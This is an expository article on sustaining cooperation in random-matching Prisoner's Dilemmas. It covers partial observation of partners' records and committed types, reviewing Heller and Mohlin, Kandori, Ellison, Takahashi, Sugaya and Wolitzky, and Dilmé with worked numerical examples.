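# Sustaining cooperation in random-matching Prisoner's Dilemmas with partial observation and committed types

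## Cooperation among strangers who see a little of each other's past

In game theory, community enforcement means keeping people honest through the reactions of the wider community when the two parties to a deal are unlikely to meet again. The standard case is a trader, Alice, who is about to deal with a stranger, Bob. Each could profit by cheating the other. Their contract leaves gaps, going to court would cost more than the deal is worth, and Alice will probably never see Bob again, so she cannot retaliate later. But she can ask around. She hears how Bob behaved in two earlier deals and decides how to treat him, knowing that somebody may one day hear how she treated Bob.

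Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, start from this example and model a whole community of such traders, a few of whom follow fixed rules regardless of the payoff. They ask when everybody else can keep cooperating. Most earlier theory assumed that every member chooses the best response to what the others do, and dropping that assumption for a tiny minority changes the answer considerably.

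### The game two strangers play

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If each player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection, two positive numbers, g and l, determine the remaining payoffs. The table shows the row player's payoffs.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −l |
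| Defect | 1 + g | 0 |

The number g is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator. The number l is what a cooperator loses when the partner defects. It is also the gain from defecting on a defector, because defecting turns −l into 0. So defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. If both players care only about this one encounter, both defect and each gets 0, when each could have had 1 by cooperating.

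One more condition, l + 1 > g, makes mutual cooperation the efficient outcome. A cheat and his victim together get 1 + g − l, which the condition keeps below the 2 that a cooperating pair gets. Without it, a community would do better if its members took turns exploiting one another. In one of Heller and Mohlin's examples, g is 1 and l is 3, so the cheat gets 2, the victim gets −3, and together they get 3 points less than a cooperating pair. Whether g or l is larger makes no difference in a single encounter, but it matters a great deal when players can see some of each other's past.

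### Why strangers have to do the punishing

Two people who play the Prisoner's Dilemma with each other repeatedly can threaten to answer a defection today with a defection tomorrow. Random matching removes that threat because players get a new partner each round, and in a very large population the chance of meeting the same partner twice is negligible. If Bob cheats Alice, any penalty has to come from someone like Carol, who meets him later and whom he never harmed.

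Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) extended the theory of repeated games to communities of this kind, where people other than the victim punish a cheater. How well this works depends on what those people know. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out in *Sustaining Cooperation* that members of small groups observe each other's behaviour accurately, and that the threat of exclusion is powerful there. Members of large groups have less information about each other.

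Carol loses nothing today by defecting to punish Bob, since defection is the better choice in any single encounter. When Dave meets her later, he hears that she once defected, but not on whom. If he punishes her for it, she had a reason not to punish Bob, but if he doesn't, he will let real cheats go unpunished too.

### The model

Heller and Mohlin model a continuum of players, so many that no single one affects the average. The players live forever and care about their average payoff per round, so a loss in the far future matters as much as a loss today. A version with discounting gives much the same results. Readers can also think of each immortal player as a dynasty, in which a protégé takes over a dead mentor's strategy and record.

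Before each encounter a player sees k actions that her partner took against earlier opponents. Chance draws the k actions from the partner's entire past, which stands in for gossip: a story about Bob may come from any year of his career. It follows that Bob cannot repair his reputation with a few weeks of good behaviour. The player then counts the defections in her sample, and that count is m. If Bob defects in a fraction x of his encounters, the count follows the binomial distribution:

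Pr(m) = [k! / (m! (k − m)!)] · x^m · (1 − x)^(k − m)

Alice hears about two of Bob's past deals, so k = 2. If Bob cheats in one deal out of ten, she sees no defections 81% of the time, one 18% of the time and two 1% of the time. In the basic model she doesn't learn how Bob's earlier partners treated him, so she can't tell whether he defected against an honest trader or a cheat.

A strategy in this setting gives a probability of defecting for each value of m from 0 to k. Players may not react to the order of the actions they see, to the date, or to their own past. Heller and Mohlin call such strategies stationary, and they rely heavily on this restriction to prove that only one kind of behaviour can support cooperation.

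They also leave out the first round. Most models of repeated play include one, so a player's strategy can depend on it, but people who trade today don't base their behaviour on the first exchange between two hunter-gatherers. Rosenthal (1979), in *Sequences of Games with Varying Opponents*, had already studied players who face changing opponents and act on stationary hypotheses about what those opponents will do. Economists still use this approach when people cannot trace interactions back to their beginning. *Informative Imitation* (2026), for example, applies it to technologies and rumours that have circulated so long that people can hardly tell when they started.

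The last ingredient is a minority of committed agents, a share ε of the population, each of whom follows one strategy from a finite list whether or not it pays. The remaining 1 − ε are normal agents, who choose whatever strategy gives them the highest long-run payoff. The assumption is motivated by a remark in Ellison (1994), *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, that in a large population it is rather implausible that everyone is rational and knows what everyone else is doing. Some people are confused, have unusual tastes, or are wrong about their neighbours. Theorists have long used committed types in models of reputation, often to represent virtuous people. In *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025), they are honest people in a population where everyone has only two encounters, one when young and one when old, linked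 by a one-bit record.

Heller and Mohlin's only firm requirement for the committed agents is that at least one of their strategies mixes, so that whoever follows it sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects after every signal. An agent who ignores records and tosses a coin meets this requirement. With k = 2, the coin-tosser shows zero, one or two defections with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, so every possible record occurs. In a community of perfect cooperators, nobody would see a defection, so a strategy could include any threat against people with bad records without anyone having to carry it out. With a few coin-tossers present, normal agents do meet bad records, and the response their strategy prescribes must be in their interest.

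### Behaviour that reproduces itself

Without a first round, the players' strategies do not by themselves settle what the players do. Suppose that k = 3, that there are no committed agents, and that everyone copies whatever the partner did most often in the sample, defecting if m is 2 or 3. Let x be the fraction of encounters in which people defect. A sample then contains two or three defections with probability 3x²(1 − x) + x³. For behaviour to persist, this has to equal x itself:

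x = 3x² − 2x³, or x(1 − x)(1 − 2x) = 0

There are three solutions under the same rule. At x = 0, everyone has a clean record, so everyone cooperates. At x = 1, everyone has a bad record, so everyone defects. At x = 1/2, records are mixed and people defect half the time.

A description of the community therefore has to include the records as well as the strategies. Heller and Mohlin define a steady state as a mix of strategies and a distribution of observed behaviour for each strategy, such that players who respond to those observations reproduce the same distributions. Every mix of strategies has at least one steady state.

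The three outcomes of the majority rule are not equally stable. If players sample only from the previous round, behaviour can drift. A community that starts with 40% defection then moves to 35%, 28%, 20%, 10% and 3%. One that starts at 60% moves to 65%, 72%, 80%, 90% and 97%, and an even split lasts only until something disturbs it.

In a companion paper, *Social Learning and the Shadow of the Past*, Heller and Mohlin (2018) work out when the starting point matters in such processes. If people see fewer than one past action on average, the starting point never matters in the long run. Two communities with different histories can act differently in the next round only because their members see different things, and with so few observations the gap between them shrinks every round. If people see more than two actions on average, there is always some rule under which the starting point determines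 which of two stable outcomes the community reaches.

Their Prisoner's Dilemma example is close to that upper line. Each player usually sees two of the partner's actions from the previous round, follows the majority, and defects with probability 51% when the sample is split. In 5% of encounters, the sample has a different size. If that size is one, any initial defection, however small, eventually spreads to everyone. If it is three, the community returns to full cooperation when initial defection is below 31%, but cooperation collapses when it is above 31%.

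### Behaviour that nobody wants to abandon

A steady state persists as long as no one changes strategy, even if some players could earn more with a different one. In a Nash equilibrium, no normal agent can raise his long-run payoff by changing strategy. When a player deviates, his record changes with his behaviour, and his partners respond to the new record. Heller and Mohlin therefore calculate his payoff after his record has come to reflect his new behaviour. Other players' records stay the same because one player has no weight in a continuum.

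Cooperation under the majority rule fails this test because a patient player can profit from isolated defections, which the rule leaves unpunished. With g = 1 and l = 3, as before, a player who defects at random in one encounter out of twenty earns an average payoff of about 1.02, against 1 for everyone else. A partner who samples three of his actions finds two or more defections only about 0.7% of the time, so the defector almost always escapes punishment.

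Heller and Mohlin use committed agents to define perfect equilibrium, an idea they adapt from Reinhard Selten's 1975 work. The definition holds fixed a list of committed strategies and the proportions in which committed agents follow them. The total share of committed agents then shrinks towards zero, with the normal agents in a Nash equilibrium at every step. A perfect equilibrium is the steady state that this sequence approaches. An equilibrium without committed agents does not qualify if there is no equilibrium close to it when their share is tiny, such as one in a million.

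Full cooperation means that normal agents cooperate with a probability that approaches one as the share of committed agents goes to zero. It also has to be defined in this limit. As long as some committed agents randomize, normal agents will sometimes meet a partner with a bad record and defect on him, and those defections enter their own records.

### Universal defection is always an equilibrium

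Heller and Mohlin first show (Proposition 1) that defection by all normal agents is a perfect equilibrium in every Prisoner's Dilemma and for every k. Suppose all normal agents defect whatever they see, and Alice considers cooperating in a fraction α of her encounters. Each time she cooperates, she loses g or l, depending on what her partner does, so her direct loss per round is at least α · min(g, l).

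She can recover this only from partners who treat her better because of her improved record. Normal agents will not, since they defect regardless. That leaves the committed agents, a share ε of the population. The chance that one of them finds any cooperation among k sampled actions is at most kα. If Alice would have defected in that encounter anyway, a partner's change from defection to cooperation is worth 1 + g to her, and the direct loss already covers the cost of her own cooperation. Her indirect gain is therefore at most ε · k · α · (1 + g). The α cancels, and always defecting is strictly better whenever

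ε < min(g, l) / (k(1 + g))

With g = 1, l = 3 and k = 2, this holds for any share of committed agents below a quarter. Heller and Mohlin use l + 1 where this calculation has 1 + g, and their printed threshold, 1/(k(l + 1)), omits the factor min(g, l). The slip doesn't affect the proposition, which requires only some positive threshold, because the share of committed agents goes to zero.

The argument does not depend on how the committed agents behave, and a larger k lowers the threshold but does not remove it. Letting people see more of each other's past is therefore not enough to bring cooperation to a community in which everyone defects, because a good record brings no benefit when others ignore it. The open question is when full cooperation is also a perfect equilibrium.

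## Checking the older cooperative strategies against committed agents

Economists had shown several times before 2018 that strangers can cooperate in any Prisoner's Dilemma. Heller and Mohlin's model also always has an equilibrium with full cooperation when there are no committed agents, and many different strategies support it. But a few committed agents, who follow fixed rules, are enough to upset the best-known of these strategies, each of which has its own weak point.

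### Contagion

The simplest strategy requires no information about partners (k = 0). In Kandori's version, each player cooperates until one of her encounters ends in anything other than mutual cooperation, then defects against everyone from that point on.

Suppose Bob defects on Alice in a community of 100. In the next round both of them defect on new partners, which makes four defectors. The number then rises to roughly 8, 15, 28, 48, 74 and 93, and after nine rounds hardly anyone still cooperates. Bob profits for a few rounds and then loses the community's cooperation for good. With g = 1, this loss deters him if his discount factor δ (the weight he gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's) is above about 0.9.

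It is harder to make Alice pass the defection on, as Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16*. After the first round, Alice knows that at most a couple of people have switched to defecting. She may prefer to slow the collapse by cooperating than to carry out the punishment. Kandori's proof therefore needs a large l, so that cooperating with someone who has already switched hurts Alice badly. The required l becomes implausibly large as the community grows.

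Ellison, in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, removed this requirement by softening the punishment. At the end of each round everyone sees the same random number between 0 and 1. If it is below a threshold q, people who have switched to defecting carry on. Otherwise there is an amnesty, and everyone goes back to cooperating. Let L(j) be the future payoff that a player expects to lose by converting one more person when j others already defect. Ellison chooses q so that a player who knows of no defection is exactly indifferent:

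(1 − δ) · g = δ · q · L(0)

Converting one more person matters less when many people already defect, so L(j) falls as j rises. Alice knows j is at least one, so for her the gain on the left is larger than the loss on the right, and she prefers to defect. If her partner has already switched, defecting gains her l and converts nobody.

The right q is the break-even discount factor divided by the actual one. In the community of 100, with δ = 0.95, q is 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95, so an amnesty comes about once in 19 rounds. Ellison also found a way to do without the public random number. With δ = 0.95, players can run two separate games, one in the odd-numbered rounds and one in the even-numbered rounds. The next round of the same game then counts for only 0.95², or about 0.90. This weakens the punishment much as the amnesties do, but leaves it just strong enough to deter Bob.

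Kandori worried that a little noise would make contagious cooperation collapse, and suspected that this is why such norms are rare. Ellison showed that it can survive if each player defects by mistake with a small probability in each round. But he noted that his argument covered only such mistakes. If one player were "crazy" and always defected, he wrote, "the contagious strategies would not support cooperation". Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, start from this warning and prove that no other strategy sustains cooperation in large anonymous communities either, if the number of such players is uncertain enough.

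Heller and Mohlin attribute the failure to players' beliefs. Suppose everyone in the community of 100 knows that one member always defects. That member starts a collapse in the first round, whatever the others do. Alice may meet only cooperators for five rounds, but she can work out that about a quarter of the community has already switched to defecting. Even in the first round, her defection would bring the collapse forward by only about a round. Amnesties don't help much, because the committed player defects again in the next round and the collapse takes only about nine rounds.

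Heller and Mohlin's own model has a continuum of agents, so a chain of defections that starts with one person never reaches more than a negligible share of the population. Bob would therefore have no reason to fear contagion.

### Good and bad labels

A community can avoid punishing the innocent by giving every player a label, which starts out good. Players cooperate with partners who have good labels and defect on those who have bad ones. A player who defects on someone with a good label gets a bad label, but defecting on someone with a bad label does not affect the defector's own. Carol can therefore punish Bob and keep her good label. This solves the problem Dave faced when he heard only that Carol had once defected.

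The idea, which Marietta Leina calls good standing, goes back to Sugden's work of 1986. Leina's thesis compares it experimentally with image scoring, a simpler reputation rule. In the version that FAO's *Co-operation and limited rationality* reproduces, a player loses good standing by defecting when the rule requires cooperation, and regains it by cooperating in one later round. Sugden called this strategy T1, and T2 would require two rounds of cooperation. Kandori proved the much more general result that a community can reach any mutually beneficial outcome by using labels that it revises systematically.

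Labels can sustain cooperation despite committed agents if someone keeps the labels accurate. Suppose a bad label is permanent and a share ε of the community chooses each action by tossing a coin. The coin-tossers soon all have bad labels, and normal agents defect on them while continuing to cooperate with one another. Patient normal agents have no incentive to deviate, because they would lose all later cooperation by defecting on a partner with a good label.

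Labels are hard to use in Heller and Mohlin's model because players don't see them and would have to infer them from k of a partner's past actions. Suppose ε is 1%, k is 2, and normal agents have so far behaved as the true labels require. They have then defected in 1% of their encounters, always with good reason. Among 10,000 partners, about 50 of the 100 coin-tossers and 196 of the 9,900 normal agents will show exactly one defection in a sample of two. About four out of five partners who show one defection therefore deserve a good label.

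If Alice defects on all of them, she mostly punishes people for having punished others. This worsens her own record, so someone will later defect on her in the same way. If she cooperates with all of them, a player who cheats only occasionally will almost never be punished.

Knowing what Bob's earlier partners did to him would help Alice, but it would not be enough to recover his label. If Bob and a partner both defected, either of them may have been punishing the other. To find out which, Alice needs the labels they had before they met, and those depend on still earlier encounters with other people. Celiktemur (2011), in *Micro Theory Reading Group*, describes this kind of status label as summarizing information of unboundedly high order. Heller and Mohlin prove that full cooperation fails in acute games, where g exceeds (l + 1)/2, even when observers see both players' actions in every sampled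 encounter.

They also argue indirectly that when observers see only the partner's own actions, the samples cannot contain enough information to reconstruct the labels. If players could reconstruct them, the labels would support full cooperation in every Prisoner's Dilemma. But Heller and Mohlin prove that, with committed agents present, full cooperation is impossible whenever g is larger than l.

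### Players who are always indifferent

*Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play* (Takahashi 2010) shows how to sustain cooperation using only a partner's past actions. In this equilibrium, players ignore their own records when they choose, and they are indifferent between cooperating and defecting after every history. Because they are indifferent, they are willing to cooperate more often with partners who have good records, which gives everyone a reason to keep a good record. Economists call such equilibria belief-free because a player can find a best response without forming beliefs about what the partner has seen.

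The case g = l = 1 with δ = 0.9 is easy to work out, because it is enough for players to see the partner's last action. Cooperating today costs Alice 1, whatever her partner does. In return, tomorrow's partner is more likely to cooperate, which is worth 1 + g = 2 to her if it happens. For Alice to be indifferent, the partner's probability of cooperating must drop after a defection by

g / (δ(1 + g)) = 1 / (0.9 × 2) ≈ 0.56

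Players always cooperate with someone who cooperated last time, and cooperate with probability 0.44 with someone who defected. A player who always defects gets 2 in the first round and 0.89 in every later one. With a discount factor of 0.9, that averages exactly 1 per round, the same as a player who always cooperates gets.

When g and l differ, one action is no longer enough. The cost of cooperating now depends on how likely the partner is to cooperate, which in turn depends on Alice's record. A player with a bad record therefore needs a different reward from a player with a good one. Celiktemur reports that no equilibrium of this kind with records of bounded length exists in such games. Takahashi lets players see each other's complete past instead, and each record then has a target payoff V between 0 and 1. Partners cooperate with probability V, and after each round the target changes to

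V_next = [V − (1 − δ) · u] / δ

where u is the payoff that the player could expect from the action she has just chosen. With g = 1, l = 3 and δ = 0.9, a clean record has a target of 1, and a single defection lowers it to 0.89. Cooperating in the next round raises it to 0.93, while defecting again lowers it to 0.79. The method works for any positive g and l, provided that δ is at least as large as both g/(1 + g) and l/(1 + l).

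Even without committed agents, the relation between g and l affects what happens after a disturbance. Suppose that a small part of the population deviates by mistake and everyone then returns to the strategy. Averaging the rule for V over the community gives the next round's rate of cooperation, P:

P_next = P − ((1 − δ)/δ) · (g − l) · P(1 − P)

If l is larger than g, cooperation recovers. With g = 1 and l = 3, it climbs from 95% to 99% in seven rounds. If g is larger, cooperation slowly disappears. With g = 2.3 and l = 1.7, it falls from 95% to 50% in about 45 rounds. If g and l are equal, cooperation stays at its level just after the disturbance.

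### What a record reveals once some agents are committed

In Takahashi's equilibrium, Alice can't use Bob's record to predict how he will treat her, because his choice depends on her record and not on his own. She gains nothing by responding to his record, but she is willing to do so because she is indifferent. Committed agents change this because some people's records then predict their behaviour.

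If a small share ε of the population in the example with g = l = 1 are coin-tossers, half of them will have defected last time. Normal agents defect on 56% of the people they see with a defection, which puts defections on their own records too. Once this settles down, a share of about 1.125ε of the population has a defection as its last action, and 44% of that group are coin-tossers. If Alice has a clean record, normal partners cooperate with her and coin-tossers defect half the time. A partner who defected last time will therefore defect on her with probability 22%, and one who cooperated will almost never do so. The 44% and 22% stay the same however small ε is, because ε cancels out.

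With g = l = 1, Alice still gains 1 by defecting whatever her partner's record shows, and she can remain indifferent. But if l is 3 and behaviour is otherwise the same, she gains 1 by defecting on someone with a clean record and 0.78 × 1 + 0.22 × 3, or 1.44, by defecting on someone with a bad record. The damage to her own reputation is the same in both cases, so it cannot exactly cancel both gains. If the community makes her indifferent between cooperating and defecting with one kind of partner, she will strictly prefer one of those actions with the other kind.

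The longer records that Takahashi uses when g and l differ have the same problem, since they too contain information about who is committed. Heller and Mohlin's argument does require at least one committed strategy to lead to a different rate of defection from that of some normal agents. If committed and normal agents all defected equally often, records would again be uninformative. Heller and Mohlin construct an equilibrium of this sort with some cooperation even though g is larger than l, but it depends on a coincidence that there is no particular reason to expect in a real community.

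Takahashi also considered a strategy that doesn't rely on indifference. Two players cooperate if neither has ever defected, and otherwise both defect. Each player strictly prefers to follow this rule if δ lies between g/(1 + g) and l/(1 + l), which is possible only when l is larger than g. With g = 1 and l = 3, the range is 0.5 to 0.75. But a player keeps a clean record only if she meets someone who also has one, so the share of clean records squares in every round. A few coin-tossers are enough to start this decline. If 1% of players start with a defection on record, the share of clean records falls from 99% to 85% after four rounds and 8% after eight.

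### Why errors are less harmful than committed agents

Takahashi proved that the belief-free equilibrium is robust to noise in people's actions and in the records others see. This seems to directly answer Heller and Mohlin, since a coin-tosser, like noise, produces defections that the strategy does not prescribe.

A past defection helps to predict future ones if it came from a committed agent, but not if it was a mistake. Suppose that everyone defects by mistake in 1% of encounters, independently each time. If Bob's record shows a defection, he may have made such a mistake, or he may have been punishing someone. Either way, he is no more likely than anyone else to make a mistake when he meets Alice, so her gain from defecting on him is the same as with any other partner, and she stays indifferent. A coin-tosser, by contrast, defected because of a disposition that he will still have in his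 next encounter.

Ellison's amnesties depend on the same distinction. Pei describes committed defectors as correlated trembles, meaning slips that always happen to the same people. If slips are independent, Alice can expect nearly everyone to cooperate after an amnesty. But if some people are committed defectors, she estimates their number partly from her own encounters, and after a run of bad ones she may see no point in returning to cooperation.

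Real communities presumably have both errors and committed agents. Heller and Mohlin's results still hold if errors are much more common, as long as there are some committed agents, but the effect can be very small. With 1% errors and one coin-tosser in 10,000 in the example above, a visible defection raises the chance that the partner will defect by only about 0.1 percentage points. If g = 1 and l = 3, that changes Alice's gain from defecting by about 0.002. In theory this is enough to undermine belief-free cooperation, which requires exact indifference. A real trader might well not notice it, so the result is better evidence that belief-free cooperation is theoretically fragile than that it would collapse quickly.

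### Invaders and the cost of looking

The same indifference causes other weaknesses in belief-free equilibria. In *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, Heller (2017) examines whether they survive when a small group tries a different strategy and more successful strategies spread. To be evolutionarily stable, a strategy must be a best response to itself and do better against any rival best response than the rival does against itself. Heller proves that a belief-free equilibrium can meet these conditions only if players repeat an equilibrium of the one-shot game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means defecting every time.

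In the worked example, if 1% of the population starts to defect unconditionally, a good record earns better treatment from only 99% of partners, because these defectors ignore records. The expected reward for cooperating falls from 1 to 0.99, while cooperating still means giving up 1. Defecting is now strictly better, and it becomes more attractive as the defectors multiply. If their share were fixed at 1%, as it is with committed agents, normal agents could restore the balance by raising the drop used as punishment from 0.556 to 0.561. No single adjustment is enough when the share keeps growing.

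Evolutionary stability may be too strict a test. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss lowers a player's payoff more than a win raises it, the only symmetric equilibrium fails the test, although it is a reasonable prediction of average behaviour over time. Heller therefore also uses a much weaker test, which an equilibrium fails only if a series of successful invasions leads from it to an evolutionarily stable strategy. Cooperative belief-free equilibria in the Prisoner's Dilemma fail this test too, and players who always defect can directly invade most of the published ones.

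Heller's theorems cover two players who meet repeatedly and privately observe imperfect signals of each other's actions, but Heller cites Takahashi's work as applying the same method to random matching. The conclusion doesn't extend to every kind of monitoring. If both players see nearly the same signals, other strategies can make cooperation evolutionarily stable.

Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, identifies a more practical weakness in Takahashi's result, which assumes that players can look at a partner's record for free and fails if looking has even an infinitesimal cost. Alice is indifferent whatever the record shows, so she gains nothing by reading it and won't do so if there is any cost. Players then have no reason to keep a good record. Awaya restores cooperation by letting players talk to each other before they act. Committed agents could in principle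 also help, because they make a record worth reading when g and l differ. Sugaya and Wolitzky credit Heller and Mohlin with showing that bad types can make cooperation more robust for this reason.

### The exception when g equals l

When g and l are exactly equal, a player gains the same amount from defecting whatever her partner does, so she can stay indifferent even if she learns something about him. In such a game, each player in effect chooses whether to give up g so that her partner gains 1 + g.

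Dilmé (2016), in *Helping Behavior in Large Societies*, shows that people can keep helping strangers in a closely related game even when some never help. In the earlier version, *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2014), each pair is randomly assigned a helper and a receiver. Players know nothing about their partners and remember only what happened to them. In a large society, their strategy comes close to tit-for-tat. The helper helps if she received help in the last round and refuses if she received none.

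Under Kandori's strategy, the number of defectors roughly doubles each round at the start. Under exact tit-for-tat, one refusal leads on average to one refusal in the next round, because the player who refused and the player who was refused each have an even chance of being a helper in that round. Dilmé's strategy is slightly more forgiving than exact tit-for-tat, so bad behaviour lasts long enough to deter people from starting it but gradually fades away. A few agents who never help don't make cooperation collapse, but full cooperation in the long run is possible only if the committed agents always help.

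Heller and Mohlin confirm that full cooperation is a perfect equilibrium when g equals l, and that many strategies support it, including belief-free ones. But none of these strategies is evolutionarily stable, and they no longer support cooperation if g and l differ at all. Dilmé finds a similar limit in an extension to trade, where traders can trust each other in equilibrium only if their payoffs separate into one part that depends on their own action and another that depends on their partner's. This separation is a reasonable assumption when someone gives up a fixed sum to help a stranger, but it is less convincing when being cheated makes one's own effort worthless or more expensive.

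Dilmé's strategy also demands more patience as the society grows, because a refusal has to find its way back to the person who started it. Let b be the loss that help prevents and c its cost to the helper. Before any committed agents enter, cooperation of this kind is possible in a society of N players only if

N ≤ (b − c) · δ / (2c(1 − δ)) + 1

If b is twice c, a discount factor of 0.9 supports cooperation among four players, 0.99 among 50 and 0.999 among 500.

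## Small and medium-sized communities with a few unconditional defectors

A few unconditional defectors are enough to ruin contagious punishment, and other strategies do no better in large anonymous communities. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) also gives an upper limit on how much cooperation any strategy can sustain in an anonymous community of a given size.

### One defector more or less

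In their model, N players meet at random, and each chooses an action without knowing who the partner is. The other assumptions can be as favourable to cooperation as one likes. Players may be extremely patient, and after each round they may even learn what every player did. But each player may be committed to always defecting.

Suppose the community has 100 members, each independently committed with probability 5%. Alice, a normal agent, is deciding whether to always defect. If she does, the others see exactly what they would see if she were committed. The table shows how always defecting changes the probabilities of the most likely numbers of permanent defectors.

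| Members who always defect | Probability if Alice follows the community's strategy | Probability if Alice always defects |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 8% |
| 4 | 18% | 14% |
| 5 | 18% | 18% |
| 6 | 15% | 18% |
| 7 | 10% | 15% |

If the community gives up cooperation whenever six or more members always defect, the probability that it gives up is 38% when Alice behaves well and 56% when she doesn't. No other rule based on the number of defectors could make this difference larger than 18 percentage points. In a community of 10,000, the largest possible difference is only 1.8 points.

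Let Δ be this largest shift. Sugaya and Wolitzky call the distribution of committed agents smooth if Δ goes to zero as the community grows. This condition holds whenever each member is independently committed with the same fixed probability. If committed agents are a small share of the community and their expected number is n̄, Δ is roughly 1/√(2πn̄), which is about 13% when n̄ is 10 and 4% when n̄ is 100.

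### Why almost everyone ends up defecting

The theorem also requires the committed agents' action to be pairwise dominant, meaning that a player who takes it earns more, by at least some fixed amount, than any player who takes a different action in the same round. Ordinary dominance instead compares two actions available to the same player. Defection in the anonymous Prisoner's Dilemma is pairwise dominant. A cooperator and a defector draw their partners from the same pool, and neither partner knows whom they face, so the defector's expected payoff is higher by at least min(g, l).

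If normal agents cooperate in a fraction γ of their encounters, committed agents therefore earn at least γ · min(g, l) more than they do. Alice can get nearly the same payoff as the committed agents by imitating them. The only drawback is that the community then has one more defector. This costs her at most (1 + g) · Δ, because a player who always defects gets between 0 and 1 + g in every round. In equilibrium she must not gain by imitating them, so

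γ ≤ (1 + g) · Δ / min(g, l) + q₀

where q₀ is the probability that no other member is committed, in which case there is nobody to compare her with. With g = 1, l = 3 and 5% committed agents, normal agents can cooperate in at most 37% of encounters in a community of 100, 12% in one of 1,000 and 4% in one of 10,000. Sugaya and Wolitzky's own formula gives looser limits in this example, because it covers every anonymous game with a pairwise dominant action.

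The bound doesn't depend on the discount factor, so making agents more patient doesn't loosen it. The share of committed agents matters less than their number. In a community of a million with 100 expected defectors, only one member in 10,000 is committed, yet normal agents can cooperate at most 8% of the time. The theorem also holds when matching is moderately uneven, if the square of the ratio between the highest and lowest meeting probabilities is below 1 + g. With g = 1, some pairs can meet up to about 1.4 times as often as others.

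The argument fails if people know too much about the number of defectors. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the artificial example of a community that knows this number is even, so a single extra defector would always be detectable. The argument is also weaker when there are very few defectors. With one expected defector in a large community, Δ is about 37%, and the bound above no longer rules out full cooperation when g = 1 and l = 3.

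If 5% of people always defect, about 60% of groups of ten contain no defector, so small groups can do better than large ones. In their first draft, Sugaya and Wolitzky suggested that communities might split up for this reason, giving up some gains from trade.

### Partners who recognise each other

Anonymity is a strong assumption, since most traders know whom they are dealing with. In *Communication and Community Enforcement*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021) let players see their partner's identity before acting and remember it afterwards. Each player is still an unconditional defector with a small independent probability.

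Recognizing past partners is enough to sustain cooperation in a community where the same people meet often. Each pair can treat its encounters as a separate two-player game and stop cooperating for good after a defection. An unconditional defector then exploits each member only once. With g = 1, l = 3, δ = 0.99 and 5% committed agents, this works for up to about 86 members. In a community of 10,000, Alice meets Bob about once in 10,000 rounds. If Bob cheats her, he gains 1 immediately and loses future cooperation with a present value of about 0.01.

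To deter a player from defecting, the rest of the community would have to punish him individually, because unconditional defectors would keep setting off any punishment aimed at everyone. But if players cannot talk, each learns only one bit of information per round, which is whether her partner cooperated. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that this is too slow when N is large compared with 1/(1 − δ), and average payoffs then fall to those of universal defection.

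The proof uses a fact about voting. When 10,000 people vote on a yes-or-no question that could go either way, each has a roughly 1% chance of deciding the result. More generally, the average influence of N people on k yes-or-no outcomes is at most about √(k/N), up to a constant factor. After 100 rounds in a community of 10,000, the average member's type has therefore had only a limited effect on what Alice has seen. She needs thousands of rounds to learn much about most individuals, and at δ = 0.99 a punishment that far away does not deter anyone from defecting.

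Players could also receive general information about the community in every round, such as the latest actions of K randomly chosen members or a rough count of how many people cooperated. Cooperation still fails unless the number of extra bits grows at least in proportion to (1 − δ)N. The proof depends on committed agents who defect persistently. Sugaya and Wolitzky left open what happens if players instead make independent mistakes.

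### What players tell each other and why others believe it

Cooperation becomes possible again if partners can talk before they act, even though their messages don't directly affect payoffs and nobody can verify them directly. In the simpler of Sugaya and Wolitzky's two constructions, each player keeps a blacklist of people she believes have defected against a normal agent. Partners exchange blacklists, add the names they receive to their own lists, and then cooperate unless their partner is on the list.

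The number of people who have heard about Bob roughly doubles each round, so in a community of 10,000, nearly everyone knows after about 17 rounds. At δ = 0.99, the cooperation he loses from then on is worth about 80 to him today, and he can gain less than 20 by cheating everyone he meets before then. Gossip can support cooperation in communities that are exponentially large in 1/(1 − δ), but not in much larger ones, because the number of people who have heard can at most double each round.

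Players have no reason to lie about their lists. Alice never puts herself on her own list, and her report affects only how her partner will treat other people. This guarantee is rather weak, because she has no reason to tell the truth either, and a small grudge could lead her to lie.

The blacklist strategy is also only approximately an equilibrium. In the unlikely event that nearly everyone is committed, Alice may conclude that Bob is the only other normal agent. They will hardly ever meet again, so she should defect on him even though he isn't on her list. Players who worry about whether others have reached this conclusion may stop cooperating even when most people are normal.

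Sugaya and Wolitzky's second construction is an exact equilibrium. Normal agents all cooperate in the first round, which shows who is committed, and they resume cooperation only after they have established by talking that enough of them are normal. Every report comes with the chain of people who passed it on. For example, Alice might tell Dave that she heard from Erin that Bob cheated Frank in round five. When players assess Bob's behaviour, they rely on chains that leave him out, so he cannot suppress or alter the news about himself. Because two people witness every encounter, a single liar cannot change what the community concludes about it.

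One particular member adjusts Bob's future treatment based on the reports, and everyone other than Bob gets the same payoff whether that treatment is good or bad. Honest reporting is therefore optimal, though again only because people are indifferent. Sugaya and Wolitzky don't regard these complicated strategies as a description of how people behave, and they leave open what would happen if some members were committed to spreading false reports.

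The messages have to be long. In the 2020 draft of the paper, Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the number of possible messages must grow exponentially with N if partners rarely meet again. A message must have room to mark each member of a sizeable fraction of the community as good or bad. A complete list for 10,000 members takes 10,000 bits, or a little more than a kilobyte. A computer can handle that easily, but it is a lot for people to go through in conversation before every deal.

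### Punishments that hurt everyone else

Cooperation can fail even when everyone can identify the defectors and sees everything they do. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, attribute this to a "population dominant action". Anyone who takes such an action earns more than the community average, by an amount at least proportional to the share of members who do something else. If committed agents always take it and their number has a smooth distribution, then in a large community normal agents almost always take it too. As before, Alice can get nearly the committed agents' payoff by imitating them, so they cannot earn much more than she does.

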